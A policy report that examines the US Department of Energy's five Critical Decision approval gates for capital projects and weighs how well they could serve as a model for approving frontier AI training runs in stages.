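# The US Department of Energy's Critical Decision gates as a model for approving frontier AI training runs in stages

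## What the Critical Decision process and a frontier training run are

The US Department of Energy (DOE) uses the Critical Decision process to approve its large construction and equipment projects. At each of five approval points, numbered CD-0 to CD-4, a senior official decides whether the department may commit more money. Many of DOE's projects are expensive and the first of their kind, because the department maintains the country's nuclear weapons, cleans up waste from weapons production and funds large physics laboratories.

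A frontier training run is the computation that produces an AI model at least as capable as the best existing ones. It takes months and costs a great deal of money, and it has natural points at which somebody could stop and look at the results. Some proposals for regulating AI would turn those points into gates, which a run may not pass until a named authority has approved specified evidence. Giving permission in such steps is called staged authorisation. DOE has decades of experience with it, and the question is how much of that experience an AI regulator could use.

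### DOE's projects and the five gates

The Department of Energy's *Program and Project Management Policy for the Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Acquisition* (2000) defines capital assets as land, structures, equipment and information technology that the federal government uses and that have a useful life of at least two years. Particle accelerators, uranium processing plants and supercomputers all qualify. Software also qualifies, but knowledge produced by research does not, so a trained AI model would be hard to classify.

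DOE's field offices oversee the contractors and subcontractors who design and build its projects (National Research Council, *Improving Project Management in the Department of Energy*, 1999). Congress supplies the money, and it funds large construction projects individually.

The rules now in force are in the Department of Energy's *Program and Project Management for the Acquisition of Capital Assets* (2026), known as Order 413.3C. Its requirements are mandatory for nearly all DOE capital projects above $50 million. The five gates are:

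- CD-0, Approve Mission Need: DOE has a need that only a physical asset can meet.
- CD-1, Approve Alternative Selection and Cost Range: DOE has compared ways of meeting the need, chosen one and estimated a range for its cost.
- CD-2, Approve Performance Baseline: DOE fixes the scope, cost, completion date and minimum performance by which it will judge the project.
- CD-3, Approve Start of Construction/Execution: the project is ready to build.
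- CD-4, Approve Start of Operations or Project Completion: the asset is ready for the people who will run it.

Each approval allows a larger commitment of resources than the one before. In *Critical decision overview*, a guide from the particle physics laboratory Fermilab, CD-1 can release design money and CD-3 releases construction money. The guide, like most public descriptions of the process, describes it under the previous Order, 413.3B. The outline still holds, but the details need checking against the new text.

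### Why the process exists

In 1990, Congress's auditors at the GAO (now the Government Accountability Office) began treating DOE's contracts and projects as a high-risk area for fraud, waste and mismanagement (GAO, *Department of Energy*, 2007). In 1996, GAO reviewed 80 major projects that DOE had run since 1980, each costing more than $100 million. DOE had completed 15 and terminated 31 before completion, and the other 34 were still under way and over budget. GAO blamed badly designed incentives for contractors, too few DOE staff able to oversee them, unclear or changing missions, and funding that arrived in instalments.

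Some of this might have reflected the difficulty of the work. But DOE had already been commissioning studies since the early 1990s from a firm called Independent Project Analysis, which compared its cleanup projects with similar ones elsewhere. The firm found that DOE's waste management projects cost 48 percent more than comparable projects in industry and other agencies, and overran their budgets by about 42 percent, against an average of about 3 percent for the others. The National Research Council committee that reported these figures could not examine the firm's statistical models and declined to vouch for them. DOE did not dispute the figures, however, and in January 1994 it stopped its environmental projects for two days so staff could discuss what had gone wrong.

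Congress had requested the National Research Council study, which found that overruns had led to cutbacks. As a result, facilities did not work as intended or opened too late to serve a purpose. The study also found that DOE often fixed a project's baseline when only 2 or 3 percent of the design was complete. A baseline set that early is close to a guess, so later overruns reflect the quality of the estimate as much as the builders' performance.

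DOE already had four gates in the late 1990s, the Critical Decisions on mission need, baseline, start of construction and completion, but nobody could make the department's offices take them seriously. Many employees told the National Research Council committee that they did not feel bound by the project guidance, and many contractors used their own management systems. Officials could also move a project into a lower category, which sent its approvals further down the hierarchy, as they did with a project to remove high-level waste from tanks at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. For anyone designing gates for AI, the most useful part of this history may be that projects formally needed approval, but the people subject to it had considerable freedom to choose who gave it.

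According to Deputy Secretary Glauthier's memorandum *Project Management Career Development Program* (2001), DOE began a reform in June 1999, partly in response to the committee's report. On 13 October 2000 Glauthier signed the first Order 413.3, the Department of Energy's *Program and Project Management for the Acquisition of Capital Assets* (2000). The order bound the whole department and raised the number of gates from four to five by adding one between mission need and baseline, at which DOE approved a preliminary range for cost, schedule and scope.

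The structure has lasted, but the cost threshold for a "major system", which needs the Deputy Secretary's approval, has risen from $400 million in 2000 to $1 billion. Order 413.3C replaced 413.3B on 5 August 2026 and took effect immediately, but projects did not have to repeat approvals they already held.

### What happens in a training run

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) divides the making of a frontier model into three stages: assembling the hardware, training the model and deploying it. The hardware is a cluster of thousands of specialised chips that work together on one computation. Training starts with a network whose weights (its internal numbers) are random, so at first it can do nothing useful.

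Developers usually train a model in two phases. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text or other data in an enormous collection, and an algorithm adjusts its weights after each batch to reduce the errors. Post-training then turns this predictor into an assistant, or an agent that can carry out long tasks, using more selective material such as sample answers, ratings of the model's replies and problems whose solutions a computer can check.

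Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, throughout training. They can stop at a checkpoint, test the saved model and resume later, and the main cost of the pause is idle hardware. A half-trained model can already answer questions, so an AI gate could rest on tests of the model itself. DOE's early gates have to rest on plans and estimates, and even a half-built accelerator can't yet accelerate particles. Tests of a checkpoint would still need care, since a checkpoint from pretraining may lack abilities that post-training will bring out.

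The usual measure of a run's size is compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications, that it uses. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks these figures, puts the largest known run, for xAI's model Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. It estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so a run that kept pace with this trend would by now have passed 10^27 FLOP. Someone has probably already done a larger run that outsiders don't know about.

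Compute also does not determine what a model can do. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a very large pretrained model released in February 2025, disappointed many people. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI itself thought it was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. A regulator can use a FLOP threshold to choose which training runs to examine, but the threshold is a much weaker guide to what the resulting models can do.

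### Time, cost and who pays

The length of frontier training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Epoch AI expects this growth to stop at around nine months, because chips and algorithms improve so quickly that a developer planning a longer run would do better to start later and train more efficiently. The trend reaches that limit around May 2027, with an uncertainty range of August 2025 to September 2029. If the trend has held, frontier runs in late 2026 last roughly seven months.

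The cost of a run follows from its compute. Epoch AI uses this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second of one chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price of one chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that the run achieves, and 3,600 converts seconds to hours. For example, a run of 5×10^26 FLOP on chips with a peak of 9.89×10^14 FLOP per second, the value in Epoch AI's calculation, would need about 350 million chip-hours at an assumed 40 percent utilisation. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $700 million. On 100,000 chips it would take just under five months.

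That agrees with the published estimates, which are rough. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts Epoch AI's figures up to July 2026 and puts the most expensive single run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. These estimates include only a share of the hardware's cost, based on how much of its working life the run takes up. Building a whole data centre costs far more. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of, Amazon and Anthropic's site at New Carlisle, cost about $35 billion. It has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips and draws about 1.1 gigawatts.

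The data centre is the closest match to a DOE capital project, and a training run is one of its uses. The data centre would cost many times DOE's $1 billion threshold for a major system, while a $700 million run would fall below it. Any dangerous capability comes from the run, which is the cheaper of the two, and by the time the run starts somebody has already paid for the building and the chips.

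Frontier training runs are privately funded. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best documented case because it published its accounts to sell shares. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. This spending covers far more than one training run, since a developer also has to run experiments and serve customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as showing $141 billion raised from investors and $131 billion still in hand. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, reported that an amended filing put planned spending above $895 billion, most of it on infrastructure, with about $448 billion due before the end of 2030.

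Much of this goes to other companies. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) lists Amazon, Google, SpaceXAI and Broadcom among the suppliers, and notes that Anthropic's annual revenue will have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to cover its commitments. Anthropic calls Amazon's cloud business its "primary cloud provider and training partner". Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A DOE project needs approval at every gate, whereas investors and suppliers fund a developer as a whole. They can refuse to fund it, but a developer with $131 billion in hand does not need their permission to start a $700 million run.

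### Protecting a buyer and protecting everyone else

DOE's gates protect a buyer from paying for something that is not ready. In 2000, the department stated its goal as delivering assets on schedule, within budget and fully able to do their job, and the goal in the 2026 Order is nearly the same. Gates on AI training would protect third parties, who neither ordered the model nor paid for it, from harm the model might do or help others do.

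A DOE project fails if it costs too much, finishes late or doesn't work. A training run could finish early, under budget and above all its developer's targets, and still be one that a safety gate should stop. The performance measures that DOE fixes at CD-2 are minimums, but a safety gate would also need maximums for at least some abilities, or proof of safeguards strong enough to make those abilities tolerable.

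Spending is also a poorer guide to danger for a training run than for a DOE project. When DOE withholds money from a doubtful project, it limits its own loss by about the same amount. Harm from a model need not grow with what the model costs to train, and it can begin before the model is deployed. Smith gives the example of a rival country stealing a model from a poorly secured cluster, and argues that rules applying only at deployment would come too late.

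DOE can stop a project by refusing to pay for it, and its process has been weakest where it lacks that power. The 2000 Order did not require privatisation projects, in which the contractor carried the risk, to follow the standard gates, and left the matter to each project's acquisition plan. The 2026 Order does not cover grants or cooperative agreements. A training run that a company funds itself is even further from the cases DOE had in mind, so a regulator would need another way to stop it.

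The contrast is not complete, because some DOE projects can also harm people nearby. For the more hazardous nuclear facilities, the Order requires safety analyses alongside the cost estimates. A DOE office that has delivered at least 90 percent of its recent projects close to their original cost and schedule may, if it meets some other conditions, take over decisions that would otherwise go higher, but the Department does not exempt it from the nuclear safety requirements. This rule gives offices with good records more freedom over money but not over safety, and an AI regulator could copy it almost unchanged.

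Smith suggests separate licences for the data centre, the training and the deployment, and names DOE as a possible home for the licensing body because of its national laboratories, its supercomputers and its experience with nuclear secrets. He does not mention the Critical Decision gates, so this report has to compare the text of the Order with proposals like his. The question for each part of the DOE process (the evidence, the reviewers, the fixed baseline, the control of money) is whether an equivalent could give an authority good grounds for letting a training run continue to its next stage, and the power to halt the run when those grounds are missing.

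## What each gate demands and what spending it permits

Before a DOE project can spend money on construction, Congress has to appropriate the money and a senior DOE official has to approve the gate that lets the project use it. That approval covers spending only "within the funds provided", so a project that passes the gate still has no money to spend in a year when Congress appropriates none.

The official who approves a project's gates is its Project Management Executive. In Order 413.3C, the Department of Energy assigns this role by total project cost (TPC), which includes research, design, construction and start-up but not the cost of running the finished facility:

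- $1 billion or more: the Deputy Secretary.
- $300 million to $1 billion: an Under Secretary.
- Below $300 million: the head of the programme office that sponsors the project.

These officials can delegate the role further down, but nobody below the head of a programme office can approve CD-0. The Deputy Secretary and the Under Secretaries can also take over the role for a cheaper project.

The Order's floor is $50 million or the legal limit for "minor construction", whichever is higher. The *DOE Financial Management Handbook* (2024) puts that limit at $34 million from February 2024, up from $10 million in late 2017. If the limit keeps rising at a similar rate, it will pass $50 million and some projects will drop out of the process without anyone amending the Order. Under Secretaries can set a lower floor for nuclear projects and complex first-of-a-kind projects while these are in development.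 An AI regulator might find that exception more useful than the threshold, because it can bring in cheap projects that are new or hazardous.

### Kinds of money

DOE asks Congress to fund each of its large construction projects by name, as a "line item". It makes the request in a project data sheet, which describes and justifies the project and accompanies the department's annual budget.

A line-item project draws on three kinds of money. Operating funds, which the programme office already has, pay for its ordinary work. Project engineering and design funds pay for turning a concept into drawings and specifications. Construction funds pay for the building and its equipment. DOE pays for some large equipment and some cleanup through other accounts. Those projects pass the same gates, but their funds have different names.

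CD-0 lets a project spend operating funds on conceptual work, CD-1 lets it spend design funds, CD-2 lets it request construction funds, and CD-3 lets it spend them.

### Need and choice of solution: CD-0 and CD-1

At CD-0, a programme office has to show a gap between what it can do now and what its strategic plan requires. It describes the gap in a mission need statement, which must not propose a particular machine, building or technology. The statement could say that scientists need to see structures a few nanometres across, but not that they need a new X-ray source. This makes it harder for the office to settle on a solution before anyone has compared the alternatives.

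The office also supplies a rough cost range. DOE expects the uncertainty in most estimates of this kind to run from 25 percent below the estimate to 75 percent above it. The range determines which official will be the Project Management Executive, so an optimistic early estimate can leave a project with a more junior executive. For the largest projects, DOE's central project management office checks the range.

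The head of the programme office approves the mission need statement, and for a project of $1 billion or more the Deputy Secretary then approves the gate. The project now formally exists and begins monthly reporting and quarterly reviews. Its name can change only if Congress requires it. Staff can use operating funds to develop concepts, and can request design funds but not yet spend them.

The mission need statement probably transfers to AI less well than any other evidence DOE demands. DOE has to justify spending taxpayers' money, but a company spending its own does not normally have to prove that anybody needs the product. A regulator worried about safety would care more about the model's likely capabilities.

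CD-1 demands much more. The project team must complete a conceptual design and report on the alternatives it considered, why it chose the one it did and how that one meets the need. The analysis of alternatives must be independent of the contractor that will build the project or manage its construction. The team also prepares a strategy for buying what it needs, a preliminary plan for carrying out the project and a plan for managing its risks. The Project Management Executive approves the appointment of a Federal Project Director, who is accountable for the project from then on.

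Major and first-of-a-kind projects also need a technology readiness assessment, which grades each critical technology on a scale from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (proven in operation). CD-1 requires level 4, where components work together in a laboratory.

Projects must also start producing safety and security evidence at this gate, well before there is anything to protect. A team planning one of the more hazardous nuclear facilities must list the expected hazardous materials, analyse the main accidents the design must withstand and make an initial judgement about which systems are essential to safety. All projects must identify their general security requirements and, where necessary, assess security risks. Smith warns about theft from a poorly secured cluster, so this timing would suit AI well because a regulator could demand evidence of security before training starts.

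The head of the programme office approves the buying strategy, and the Project Management Executive approves the gate. The project may then spend design funds. If the top of its cost range is below $100 million, it has two years to use them unless the Project Management Executive grants more time.

The cost range approved at CD-1 is provisional. If the cost fixed at CD-2 exceeds the range, the project only has to notify the Project Management Executive. But if the top of the original range grows by more than 50 percent before CD-2, the programme office must reconsider its choice of alternative. For a project with a range of $400 million to $600 million, that happens when the top passes $900 million. The Project Management Executive must then approve a revised CD-1 that updates the range and either selects a new alternative or reaffirms the old one.

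The rule makes officials reconsider their choice, because the best option at $600 million may not be the best at $900 million. They can still reaffirm the same choice at the higher price, so the rule doesn't stop a project from becoming very expensive. An AI regulator could apply the same rule to planned compute or predicted capabilities. A developer approved for a run of 10^27 FLOP that later planned to use 2×10^27 would have to justify the larger run, even if the model had not yet exceeded any capability limit.

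### Plan, construction and operation: CD-2 to CD-4

DOE requires a fairly mature design before it fixes the performance baseline at CD-2. The more hazardous nuclear facilities need a design that is at least 90 percent complete, including final drawings ready for bidders or builders, a detailed cost estimate and clear criteria for testing the safety of every subsystem. Other projects need a design good enough to support a baseline with 70 to 90 percent confidence.

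Critical technologies in major and first-of-a-kind projects should by this gate have reached readiness level 7, at which a full-scale prototype works in realistic conditions. A Project Management Executive who wants to go ahead with less mature technology has to justify this to the department's senior advisory board. The project also needs its final environmental assessment or impact statement, an updated execution plan and a year-by-year funding profile. Reviewers from outside the project check the baseline before the executive signs it.

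After CD-2, DOE can ask Congress for the full cost of the project, but it still can't start building. For national security projects, Congress also bars DOE from starting construction, with some exceptions, if the current cost estimate is more than 25 percent above the figure in the latest data sheet given to Congress. DOE's internal approval doesn't override this limit.

For CD-3, the team must finish and review any remaining design work, update its quality assurance programme, complete its security risk assessment and write a health and safety plan for the building site. If the project needed an environmental impact statement, the responsible authority must also have issued its formal decision on it. After approval, the project may commit all the money it needs to finish, within both its total project cost and the funds Congress has provided.

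CD-3, the approval to start construction, releases more money than any other gate. A project that stays within its baseline then needs no further Critical Decision until it is complete, although officials hold quarterly reviews, larger projects have peer reviews at least once a year, and Congress usually provides the money in annual instalments. DOE concentrates its gates before the expensive work, when changing a design is cheap. In AI, the expensive work is training, and much of the most useful evidence appears during it, as the model gains abilities. A regulator that copied DOE's sequence exactly would have no gates during that period.

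At CD-4, the Federal Project Director verifies that the project has met its key performance parameters, the minimum results set at CD-2. The team also supplies a plan for handing the facility to its operators, and DOE assesses whether the facility is ready to operate. The more hazardous nuclear facilities need a full safety analysis and a formal readiness review. The Project Management Executive then signs a document comparing the project's scope, cost, performance and completion date with the original baseline. The completion date is the date of that signature.

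The facility may still be far from full performance at CD-4, since DOE accepts that reaching it can take years. For a nuclear or chemical processing plant, the programme office decides whether CD-4 requires a trial with radioactive material, so a plant can count as complete before it has processed any. This separation between building a hazardous thing and using it is hard to reproduce in AI, because the developer's staff can use a model as soon as it is capable enough, perhaps while training continues. A gate only at the end would miss this internal deployment (use inside the company before or without a public release).

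### One project through all five gates

The National Synchrotron Light Source II, at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, is a useful example because it is a large science project without the extra requirements of a nuclear facility. Its ring is about half a mile around. Electrons travel through it at nearly the speed of light and give off very bright X-rays, which researchers use to study materials, batteries and proteins.

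DOE approved CD-0 in August 2005 and CD-1 in July 2007. Congress provided about $60 million for design over three fiscal years. In January 2008, DOE approved CD-2, with a total project cost of $912 million and a completion date of June 2015. The next month, its budget request included $66 million for the first year of construction.

CD-3 followed in January 2009. Soon afterwards, the economic stimulus act brought forward $150 million of the construction money, which let work go faster without raising the total. DOE approved CD-4 in March 2015, three months early and within the $912 million.

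The whole process took 115 months, 74 of them between CD-3 and CD-4. Roughly four-fifths of the money was for construction. The first four gates let officials stop the project before most of the spending, but passing them took three and a half years. A frontier training run lasts months, so a developer would probably have replaced the planned model before it reached the equivalent of CD-3.

### Lawful ways round the sequence

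DOE adapts its five-gate process to some projects, a practice called tailoring. It may merge or split gates, accept equivalent documents, run steps in parallel or make one decision for a group of similar projects. The Federal Project Director must explain the changes as early as possible before the affected gate, and the Project Management Executive must approve them. Tailoring doesn't let a project omit requirements, and it doesn't apply to nuclear safety requirements, which federal regulations separately scale to the hazard.

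Merging gates suits projects that DOE already understands well. A road or an office building may pass CD-1, CD-2 and CD-3 on the same day. The project team requesting this asserts that further study of alternatives would bring no advantage, that it knows the requirements well and that it can already set a cost and schedule. Few frontier training runs could meet that standard, though a developer retraining an existing model with small changes might.

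Cleanup projects often merge gates for another reason. Environmental law may already have required regulators and the department to agree on what to clean up and how. For many demolition projects, a memorandum describing the work and the legal framework can then satisfy CD-0 and CD-1 together, so the department doesn't repeat a decision that has already been made. An AI regulator could likewise accept evidence that a developer had already produced for another authority, if both authorities needed to answer the same question.

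Phasing divides a large project into smaller ones, each of which has to produce something complete and usable. The subprojects can share CD-0 and CD-1, but each needs its own CD-2. The Order illustrates this with four invented projects:

| Project | Cost range at CD-0 or CD-1 ($ million) | Cost at CD-2 ($ million) |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 20–50 | 40 |
| B | 50–100 | 80 |
| C | 100–200 | 200 |
| D | 75–150 | 140 |
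| Total | 245–500 | 460 |

Subproject A can start construction while subprojects C and D still have only cost ranges. Savings on one subproject can go into a common reserve for the others. The large project gets a final baseline only when its last subproject has one.

Releasing a training run's compute in tranches would resemble phasing a project, but a partly trained model is not always a separate, usable product as a finished building is. Phasing also has a weakness that a regulator should avoid copying. Once a project is split, the cost of each subproject determines who approves its later gates, so dividing a $1.2 billion project into five equal parts could move approval from the Deputy Secretary to the heads of programme offices. This resembles the old problem at Savannah River, where officials moved a project into a lower category. The department guards against late splitting by treating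 the break-up of a project after CD-2 as a breach of its baseline.

A project can also buy some things early. Large magnets or specialised vessels may take years to arrive, and waiting for CD-3 to order them would delay the rest of the project. The Project Management Executive can therefore approve a long-lead procurement, called CD-3A, even before CD-2. The approval covers only the specified purchases, which still need funding. The Federal Project Director has to consider how mature the design is, since a later change could make an early purchase useless.

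AI chips would be an obvious candidate for early purchase approval, but approving the purchase makes it harder for an official to refuse the training run later. Using chips accounts for most of the cost of training, so the developer will reach the next gate with an expensive cluster sitting idle. A regulator could reduce the pressure by approving the purchase only if the developer has another permitted use for the chips.

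The 2026 Order goes further and allows some permanent construction before CD-3, under the name CD-3X. A project can pour concrete or put up structural steel if its design is mature enough and the risk is acceptable. Either the Project Management Executive or the DOE field office must agree, so a local office may be able to let construction begin on a project that needs the Deputy Secretary's approval at CD-3. The Order's main requirements give no figures for design maturity or acceptable risk.

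The rules for CD-3X are also not fully consistent with the rest of the text, which still describes CD-3A as the only case in which a project may take a gate out of sequence. Under a footnote, both kinds of early work are separate from CD-2 and CD-3 for the purposes of budget laws, but their cost counts toward the project's total. In AI regulation, such an exception could cover the activity that the gate was meant to control. A regulator that let a developer begin "early training" before the training gate would have little left to decide at that gate.

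The last exception to the sequence lets DOE request construction money before CD-2, if the Project Management Executive approves. The federal budget process is slow, so a project that waited until CD-2 to ask might not receive the money for another year or more. The project still can't spend construction funds until it has passed CD-2 and CD-3, except on approved long-lead items.

In return, a project that requests construction money early has to reach CD-2 within two years of the budget's submission to Congress. If it doesn't, further requests for construction money need the Deputy Secretary's approval. The top of the CD-1 cost range also becomes the default baseline, and the cost approved at CD-2 may not exceed it. A project on the ordinary route can exceed its range after notifying the Project Management Executive. The stricter cap gives the project team a reason to set the top of the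 range generously.

This arrangement might suit AI better than the exceptions that allow early work. A developer could start a long review before its evidence was complete if it accepted an expiry date and a fixed limit on the run. The regulator would save time without allowing any training early.

### What changed in 2026

The previous Order, which the Department of Energy issued in 2010 and last amended in June 2023, had the same five gates and required mostly the same documents. The largest changes are in who must approve a project and how much it can do without approval.

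| Provision | Order 413.3B, as amended in 2023 | Order 413.3C, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deputy Secretary approves gates from | $750 million | $1 billion |
| Under Secretaries approve gates from | $100 million | $300 million |
| Order is mandatory above | $50 million | $50 million or the minor construction limit, whichever is higher |
| Laboratory contractors taking over project authority | No general provision | Possible below $300 million, and above it for some low-risk projects |
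| Permanent construction before CD-3 | CD-3X appears in a footnote, without a rule permitting such work | Allowed under CD-3X |
| Contractor's system for tracking cost and progress | DOE's project management office certifies it from $100 million | Contractor certifies its own |
| Cost increase after CD-2 that needs the Deputy Secretary | The lesser of $100 million or 50 percent | The lesser of $250 million or 50 percent |
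| Climate and sustainability evidence | Required at CD-1, CD-2 and CD-3 | No longer in the lists for those gates |
| Record an office needs for exemption from some central controls | 90 percent of projects within 10 percent of original cost | 90 percent within 10 percent of original cost and schedule |

Nearly all of these changes loosen the process. The main exception is the exemption test, which now counts schedule as well as cost. US consumer prices have risen by about half since 2010, which would more than account for the Deputy Secretary's higher threshold, but not for the tripling of the threshold at which a project goes to an Under Secretary.

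Under the new Order's thresholds, the $912 million light source at Brookhaven would need only an Under Secretary's approval, rather than the Deputy Secretary's as under the old Order. Approval of a $200 million project moves from an Under Secretary to the head of the office proposing it.

The provision on contractors may be a bigger change than the thresholds. Private companies and universities run most of DOE's national laboratories under contract. The Project Management Executive may now delegate "project authority" to such a contractor, in writing, after considering the project's cost, complexity and risk. The contractor must give the programme office an execution plan, performance measures and milestones. It is unclear whether project authority includes approving the Critical Decisions. If it does, the organisation carrying out the project could also decide when the project is ready to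 proceed.

For routine laboratory buildings, that might save time at little risk. For frontier AI, the equivalent would be a developer approving its own training run, which developers can already do without a regulator. Cost would also be a poor test of when to allow this, because training a model of a given capability becomes cheaper as chips and algorithms improve. Under a fixed dollar threshold, developers could therefore approve runs for increasingly capable models. Raising the threshold over time, as DOE does, would make that worse.

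The rules on early budget requests also changed slightly. If DOE takes too long to schedule the meetings needed for approval, the resulting costs and delays now go into the project's final baseline, so the project isn't held to a schedule that DOE's own reviewers made impossible. AI developers would probably want a similar rule, because an idle cluster is expensive. But a safety regulator should compensate for its own delays with time or money, not by requiring less evidence that the model is safe.

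### Why a refusal works

If an Under Secretary refuses CD-3, the programme office can't raise money from investors or borrow from a bank to build the project anyway. Federal law restricts appropriated money to the purposes for which Congress provided it, so the office can't simply move funds from another project. DOE pays the contractor, which has no reason to build a government facility at its own expense.

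A project that fails its gate stops for lack of money, and the programme office has to produce better evidence, change the project or give up. DOE therefore doesn't need to send inspectors to find unapproved accelerators or fine the people building them. The whole sequence depends on this control over funding, although the Order does not state it as a principle.

A refusal has less effect when the applicant already has money. For example, a programme office can do a lot of early thinking with its operating funds, and a project that DOE finances by other means leaves the process after CD-1. Each kind of early approval also leaves officials with less to withhold at the next gate.

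A frontier developer with its own cash may already have the chips and an electricity contract when it applies to start training. DOE keeps funds for design separate from funds for construction, but a cluster approved for small experiments or for serving customers can also run a frontier training job. If a regulator refused permission and did nothing else, the developer could still start the run the same day.

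## Who checks the evidence at each gate

A Project Management Executive can't check every drawing and cost estimate, so DOE uses reviewers. Its 2026 Order ties most reviews to a project's cost, and a $90 million project can pass CD-0 without an independent review.

### Reviews by cost

DOE's Office of Project Management, a central office separate from the offices that sponsor projects, reviews the larger projects. Smaller projects are reviewed by a project management support office, which works for an Under Secretary or the head of a programme office. The table shows the main reviews for a project without serious nuclear hazards.

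| Gate | Below $100 million | $100 million to $300 million | $300 million to $1 billion | $1 billion or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CD-0 | None | None | Central office reviews the statement of need | Central office reviews the need and the cost range |
| CD-1 | None | None | Central office reviews the cost range or makes its own estimate | Central office reviews the cost range or makes its own estimate |
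| CD-2 | Support office reviews the baseline | Support office reviews the baseline; central office estimates the cost | External independent review; central office estimates the cost | External independent review; central office estimates the cost |
| CD-3 | Support office reviews readiness to build, unless the executive waives this | As at left; central office also estimates the cost | Support office review, unless waived; central office estimates the cost | External independent review; central office estimates the cost |

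People from outside the project team also have to review the design before CD-1, CD-2 and CD-3, whatever the project costs. Before CD-4, somebody has to assess whether the facility is ready to operate, but for a non-nuclear project the Order doesn't require that person to be an outsider.

An independent cost review examines the project team's estimate and the assumptions behind it. An independent cost estimate takes more work, because the estimators calculate their own figure from the same technical and procurement information the project team has. The difference is roughly like that between reading an AI developer's test report and testing the model yourself. Independent testing isn't much use unless the tester has the same access to the model as the developer's own staff.

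An external independent review is broader. Staff from the central office and experts they hire from outside DOE judge whether the project can meet its proposed baseline or is ready to build.

Congress has protected one of these checks, the independent cost estimate. According to GAO's *DOE Project Streamlining*, published in July 2026, spending laws since 2011 have barred DOE from using money to approve CD-2 or CD-3 for a project above $100 million without one. Three weeks after GAO's report, the new Order raised the threshold for external baseline reviews and regular peer reviews from $100 million to $300 million, but left the threshold for the cost estimate at $100 million. If legislators want a check on AI training runs to last, they should probably put it in the statute, because an agency under pressure to move faster can relax its own rules.

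In peer reviews, experts from elsewhere in the department and its laboratories examine a project's technical work, management and costs. These reviews are useful because they continue during construction, when a project may go years without a gate. GAO found in 2008 that frequent peer reviews had helped DOE's Office of Science catch problems early, and took the office off its high-risk list the following year. A training run would need similar reviews between its gates, though an annual review would come too late for a run that lasts seven months.

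### How independent the reviewers are

The Order has a sensible rule that a project's owner should not be its only cost estimator at any stage. The second estimator should come from outside the line manager's chain of command. An owner who wants a project approved has a reason to estimate low, and may do so without being dishonest.

Projects below $1 billion don't need an independent check of their cost at CD-0, and those below $300 million don't need one at CD-1. If a programme office wants a second estimator for these early figures, it has to find one itself, even though the figures help determine who will approve the project.

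DOE defines an independent office as one that the project's sponsor does not supervise, direct or control. The central office meets that definition. A support office arguably doesn't if it reports to the head of the programme office sponsoring the project, but it can still validate any baseline below $300 million.

Two committees advise on the larger projects. The Project Management Risk Committee consists of federal employees, many of them senior project managers from the programme offices. It examines projects of $300 million or more before each gate from CD-1 onwards, and the largest at CD-0 too. It tries to reach consensus and records any dissenting votes. The Energy Systems Acquisition Advisory Board then considers projects of $1 billion or more. Its members include the Under Secretaries, the General Counsel and the Chief Financial Officer, and it votes by majority.

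Neither committee can stop a project. The Deputy Secretary both chairs the Advisory Board and receives its recommendation. For projects under $1 billion, the Project Management Executive appoints and chairs a similar board and can fill it with subordinates, as long as at least one member comes from another office.

The central office has more power at CD-2, where it has to validate the baseline of any project of $300 million or more before the department can include the project in its annual budget. Its objection can therefore hold up funding. Elsewhere, reviewers mostly rely on the requirement that the project team respond. Under the previous Order, a team had to document its reasons when reviewers found that its project had omitted or altered a requirement, according to EFCOG's *Project Reviews For Capital Asset Projects*, a set of training slides from a group of DOE contractors.

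All these people still work for a department that wants its projects built. That might be tolerable for cost control, because Congress and GAO also watch the spending. An AI developer's internal reviewers also work for an organization that wants its projects to go ahead, but no outside body routinely sees their evidence. The part of the DOE system most worth copying is probably how it hires external reviewers. Private experts do much of the work, but the central office selects them, so an expert who upsets one project team doesn't lose the next job.

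### The safety track for nuclear facilities

DOE runs a second set of checks on projects that could cause a nuclear accident. Federal rules put a facility in Hazard Category 1 if an accident could cause harm beyond the site, Category 2 if it could cause harm across the site, and Category 3 if it could cause harm only nearby. Any project in these categories that falls under the Order must go through the second set of checks, so a $60 million nuclear facility gets safety reviews that a $900 million telescope does not.

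By CD-0, the head of the programme office appoints a Safety Basis Approval Authority, an official who approves the safety documents. The Project Management Executive still approves the gates. The safety evidence develops with the design:

1. At CD-0, DOE records what it expects of the design's safety, as far as anyone can specify it.
2. Before CD-1, the project team writes a strategy for making the design safe and a first report on its hazards. An independent review checks whether any safety control would be so expensive or complex that DOE should choose a different design.
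3. When the preliminary design is complete, the team updates the hazard analysis. Experts whom DOE selects decide whether final design should go ahead, and a technical review checks that the project has enough qualified safety staff.
4. Before CD-2, the team submits a preliminary safety analysis of the nearly finished design. The Approval Authority responds with a written evaluation.
5. Before CD-4, the team completes the analysis and sets technical safety requirements, which are limits and actions that the operators must observe. A readiness review then checks whether the facility and its staff can start operating safely.

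The project team does the analysis and DOE evaluates it at each step, so the team can't save all its safety arguments for the end, when the building exists and refusing approval would be very expensive.

This track has weak points too. The head of the sponsoring office appoints the Approval Authority, and the Federal Project Director, who is responsible for cost and schedule, has to concur with the Authority's written evaluations. An AI regulator should leave out the concurrence requirement. The director of a training run should be able to correct factual errors in a safety evaluation but shouldn't have a say in its conclusion.

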